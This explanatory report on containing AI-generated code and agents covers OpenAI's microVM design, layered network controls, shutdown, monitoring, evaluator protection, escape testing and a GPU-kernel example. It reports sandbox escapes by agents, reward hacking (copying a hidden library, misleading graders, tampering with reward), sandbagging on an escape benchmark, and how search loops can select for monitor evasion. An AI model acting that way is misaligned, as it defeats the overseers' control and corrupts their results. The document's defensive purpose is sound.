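The most detailed published change to a laboratory's containment came from OpenAI. During its response to the Hugging Face incident, the company moved every workload on its container-based research system into a microVM, cut off all outgoing connections at first, and eventually removed the package service altogether. Its August report then set out a longer-term design:

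- Untrusted or high-risk code written by models must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- Two separate layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and the other in the surrounding cluster of machines.
- High-risk code may not reach the internet directly or through another system. At most, it can use a service that supplies stored copies of web content for specific tasks.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any shared service that the code can still contact.
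- Staff will be able to stop evaluations by type of work, agent or task.

Some of this was unfinished in August. OpenAI was still developing the shutdown tools and replacing or restricting shared services.

The second network layer addresses the July incident, in which the outer controls blocked an agent's direct connection but trusted the package service. Under the new design, a service that an agent has taken over should still be subject to its own restrictions, which neither the agent nor the service should be able to edit.

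Two layers help much less if they can fail together. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw that an agent can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both layers fail is one in a million. If both layers run the same firewall software or accept the same administrator's password, one flaw may open both, and the chance could be close to one in a thousand. OpenAI therefore asks for independent controls, and expects agents to attack the systems that manage the controls as well.

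Ending a process is not enough to shut down an agent. Turner reports that the NCSC wants operators to be able to cut an agent's network access and its link to the model immediately. In a code search, the operator must also stop the queue that launches new programs and freeze the database, or the next round may repeat the escape. *Securing AI testing environments*, published by Australia's cyber security agency in November 2026, advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown beforehand.

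### Requirements for four kinds of search

Most of this advice concerns capable agents, because agents caused the incidents. Operators of simpler searches have to infer their requirements from past sandbox failures. Entries in italics in the table below are such inferences. The others name the organisation whose rule or advice they follow.

| What the search runs | Host boundary | Network | Credentials | Monitoring |
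|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas in a restricted language | *A separate process with limits on time and memory* | *None* | *None in the process* | *Crashes and impossible scores* |
| General programs from a weak model | *A hardened container, ideally with a WebAssembly runtime inside* | *None* | *None in the sandbox* | *Also refused system calls and connections* |
| General programs from a frontier model | OpenAI: a virtual machine | OpenAI: no direct or indirect route to the internet | *None in the virtual machine* | OpenAI: alerts on attempts to get round network limits |
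| Agents with tools or security tasks | OpenAI: a virtual machine; Anthropic: the model tries to escape before the first run | Anthropic: only the model's interface | Anthropic: access keys outside the sandbox; NCSC: a separate identity for each agent, with short-lived credentials | Anthropic: a live monitor that ends the run; NCSC: logs that nobody can alter |

The third row is based on the assumption that general programs from a frontier model count as untrusted code under OpenAI's rule. Even a 20-line function can warrant a virtual machine, because the model that writes it can also write an attack, and the operator won't read most of the programs. A virtual machine may be excessive for such a function on a patched host with no secrets. But a microVM adds only about an eighth of a second per program, so the overhead is small unless the search needs special hardware.

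The division between weak and frontier models will move. A model a year behind today's best may still be able to exploit many published kernel flaws, so the operator should test the model to decide which row applies, rather than go by its age or price. A search moves from the second row to the third as soon as somebody connects it to a better model, which may take only a one-line change in a settings file.

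Credentials are the easiest requirement to get right. A candidate program that only computes a result needs no credentials, and if the sandbox contains none, a program that escapes gains less. Agents are harder because they may need credentials to fetch code from a private store. The NCSC suggests a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the credential to each approved request. Giving each agent its own identity also lets responders see what each one did and switch one off without stopping the others.

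### Monitoring without training the search to hide

In July, Anthropic relied mostly on reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or leave the test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A monitor used in a search, unlike one used in a single test, can favor programs that evade it. Suppose 100 programs attempt something forbidden and the monitor catches 90. If the loop gives those 90 a score of zero, the ten the monitor missed survive and become parents of later programs, so the search selects for whatever made them hard to detect. Anthropic faced this problem in reinforcement learning, where the model itself could learn to avoid the monitor, so it used a modified classifier designed not to reward evasion.

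In an evolutionary search, the safer response to a confirmed escape attempt is to pause, let a person find out how the program got that far, and remove its relatives from the database. Pausing after every false alarm would make a long search impossible, so the monitor must raise few false alarms. A refused connection is a good signal when the program should never use the network. A language model's opinion that code looks suspicious is a poor signal, because strange code is normal in a search.

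People can also make a working monitor ineffective by dismissing its warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar decision about the package service in June.

### Protecting the score

In reinforcement learning, letting a model cheat its evaluator may eventually make it more likely to attack its sandbox. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. It had not behaved this badly before that training. Another language model simulated all the tool calls, so the experiment shows a tendency rather than a working escape. Operators still have a security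 reason to fix an evaluator whose only flaw is that it produces wrong scores.

The first defence is to run the evaluator where the candidate program can't reach it. Running the evaluator in a separate process stops the program from changing the scoring code in memory, but the two may still share files. A separate container can remove the shared files, but the two still share a kernel. If the evaluator runs on a separate machine, the two are connected only by the data they exchange.

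That connection can still allow too much. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The library was stored in a separate environment, and the agent could send it inputs and look at the outputs. The agent found that the connection also let it write files into that environment. It used this to get at the library, copied it into its answer, and received the reward.

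A safer channel accepts only one simple format with a fixed maximum size, such as a list of numbers. The evaluator can then read the answer without using a library that might execute code hidden in the answer. Free text needs extra caution when a language model does the grading. Some of OpenAI's agents printed messages intended to mislead an automated grader, and some tried to put malicious code into the evaluator's container. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed altered the records its graders and monitors use.

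The evaluator should also calculate the score itself from the returned data. The cap set problem shows how cheap this can be. The program returns a list of vectors, and the evaluator ignores anything the program claims about their number. It checks that every vector has the right length, contains only 0, 1 and 2, and appears once. For each pair of vectors $a$ and $b$, exactly one third vector completes a line:

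$$c = -(a + b) \bmod 3$$

If $c$ is in the list, the set breaks the rule. A set of $m$ vectors has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so checking FunSearch's record of 512 takes 130,816 lookups, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second. Even a program that spent its whole time limit trying to cheat would need to return a valid set to get a good score.

This works whenever an answer is easier to check than to find. It doesn't work for a function that has to be right on every possible input, where the evaluator can only test samples. Suppose a program gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs. Its chance of passing $k$ fresh random tests is

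$$0.99^k$$

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests, so a search that produces a million such programs would let roughly 49,000 through. Reducing the chance to one in a million takes about 1,375 tests. An operator can save time by running a few hundred tests on each program during the search and many more on the programs it selects. Random tests still miss a program that fails only on inputs the generator never produces.

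The tests must also stay hidden, and each score reveals something about them. If an evaluator reports which of 100 hidden tests a program passed, it returns up to 100 bits of information. If it reports only the number passed, it returns less than 7 bits, because there are only 101 possible totals. A search that runs for long enough can still learn from the totals, so the operator should reserve a final set of tests that never influences which programs the search keeps. But less feedback also makes it harder for the model to improve programs that don't exploit the tests. A reasonable compromise is to give detailed errors for a few public examples and only a total for the rest.

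Finally, the operator should rerun the best programs in a fresh environment with new inputs. This removes planted files, answers held in memory and anything else that earlier programs left behind. Amazon's training system does something similar for every submission. A program that exploits a flaw in the test will pass again, so the second evaluation should use a different implementation of the scoring code where practical. A person should then read the few programs that matter.

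### Evidence that a sandbox will hold

An operator can't run enough clean trials to prove that a large search is safe, so they need to combine several kinds of evidence that the sandbox will contain it. The most basic is a check of the sandbox's configuration. Before the search starts, a harmless test program inside the sandbox tries to do things the rules forbid, such as contacting an outside address, reading a marker file on the host and exceeding its memory limit. The search begins only if every attempt fails. Running the same program in a deliberately open sandbox confirms that the test can detect a problem. This kind of check would probably have exposed the internet connection left open in Anthropic's evaluations.

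A long search needs more than one check at the start. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, so it is adding regular automated tests. In a week-long search, repeating the check whenever a machine restarts or its settings change would add very little overhead.

The second kind of evidence is a record of how quickly the hosts receive security updates, measured in days from the public description of a flaw to the installation of a fix on the last affected machine. A fully updated host can still be vulnerable. GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an updated machine, and patches for Copy Fail took a long time to arrive. The operator therefore needs to decide in advance what to do when a serious flaw has no fix, such as disabling the affected feature or pausing the search.

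The third requirement is adversarial testing. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt, internet access is off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic wants this testing to be long because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. In a code search, the tester should have at least as many tokens as the search will use, and a separate attempt should target the evaluator.

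The operator has to repeat the test whenever a better model replaces the current one or the sandbox gains a new service. A model may also hold back during the test, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done on SandboxEscapeBench. To check for this, the tester can plant a known weakness in a copy of the sandbox. If the model doesn't find that weakness either, its failure to escape the real sandbox is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

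Proofs are the strongest evidence where they apply, but each one covers a particular version of particular code, as Wasmtime's outdated proof showed. An operator who relies on a proof should check which version it covers and which parts of the system it assumes are correct.

A useful assurance statement might read: "These microVMs have no network card, an automatic check confirms that at every start, the hosts have received kernel fixes within three days for the past year, and the model now writing the programs failed to escape in 200 attempts with the search's full token budget." A reviewer can check whether each part is true, but has nothing specific to check in a statement like "The code runs in a secure sandbox."

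### An example: faster code for graphics processors

Suppose a company uses a frontier model to search for faster GPU routines and plans to run 10,000 candidates. The main threat to the host is the GPU driver, which runs inside the host's kernel in an ordinary container setup. The main threats to the score are answers left over in GPU memory and a timer that stops before the routine finishes.

The company should start by checking the tasks, before the search generates any candidates. When METR re-evaluated KernelBench, its quality filters removed 43 tasks, according to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab. In some, the correct answers were within the evaluator's permitted error of zero, about 0.01, so a routine that returns only zeros can pass. The lab repaired most of the faulty tasks instead of dropping them, and aimed for tests that take 1 to 15 milliseconds.

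To protect the host, the company can give a virtual machine a whole graphics processor and run the driver inside that machine. The virtual machine needs no network card or credentials. Source code goes in through a simple channel, and output numbers and times come back. The compiler also processes untrusted code, so it should run in a sandbox too, though that sandbox may not need a graphics processor.

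A fresh virtual machine for every candidate would be safest. If starting one took 30 seconds, 10,000 starts would use about 83 hours of expensive hardware. Running 100 candidates in each machine would cut the startup time to 50 minutes, but a candidate could interfere with the 99 others. The company might accept that during the search and give only the winners a fresh machine. If it found that one candidate had tampered with anything, it would have to treat every score from that machine as doubtful.

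To check correctness, the evaluator can calculate the right answer on another machine, which keeps the answer out of the memory a candidate uses. Before each run, the evaluator fills the output memory with values that can't be correct, so a routine that does nothing returns those values and fails. The inputs should come from several kinds of random distribution, as the Stanford researchers recommend, because numbers clustered around zero can hide errors.

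Timing is harder to protect because nobody can recompute it from the output. If a candidate includes ordinary Python as well as the graphics routine, that Python may be able to alter the timing functions in its own process. To prevent this, the company can accept only the routine and run it from the company's own code, which must wait for the processor to finish all work before reading the clock. Accepting only the routine also rules out some legitimate improvements, such as a better way of combining several routines.

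A candidate that takes over the virtual machine could still falsify the clock inside it, so the host should time the whole job as well. If the machine reports 10,000 runs of 0.2 milliseconds each, the job should take about 2 seconds. If the host clock shows 20 seconds, something is wrong, though the cause may not be tampering.

The evaluator then rejects any run time below the hardware's physical limit. The Stanford researchers suggest also investigating results very close to the limit, since the estimated limit assumes perfect use of the processor, which real routines rarely achieve. The company reruns the best candidates on a second physical machine, and an engineer reads them to see whether they do the computation themselves or call an existing library. The company can keep a result that calls a library if it finds that acceptable, but it shouldn't report the result as a discovery.

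These controls don't protect the graphics processor itself. A routine might hang it or exploit a flaw in its hardware, and the problem would carry over to the next virtual machine that uses it. Resetting the processor between virtual machines, and never sharing it with another customer's work during the search, would reduce that risk. These steps would also leave much less to gain from an escape if the machine held nothing else of value.

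### What isolation costs

Containment usually adds little computing time. The bigger drawbacks are engineering work, delay and less realistic tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after its August disclosure and could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October. In the meantime, it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of it was still paused at the end of August.

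A serious objection to isolation in security testing is that it makes tests less realistic. An isolated model can't look up a newly published flaw or download an attacker's usual tools, so a test may underestimate what the model could do in the real world. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes an industry discussion about running such tests on the live internet, which would reverse a generation of practice. But an operator who opens the connection gives up the one control that would have prevented the harm in Anthropic's and AISI's cases. A local copy of the needed tools and documents preserves much of the realism. Where it doesn't, Anthropic says it will first assess whether its partners can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

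Most code searches don't need internet access. A mathematical function, a circle packing or a graphics routine behaves the same with or without it. Agents that repair real software have legitimate uses for a connection, but the operator can supply a fixed collection of packages in advance. The operator can also run the reference solutions under the final restrictions to find tests that isolation has broken.

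A new search needs the most supervision in its first days. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early experiments only during office hours, when people can intervene, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This schedule might add several days to a search expected to take a week, but it limits how long an overlooked mistake can run.
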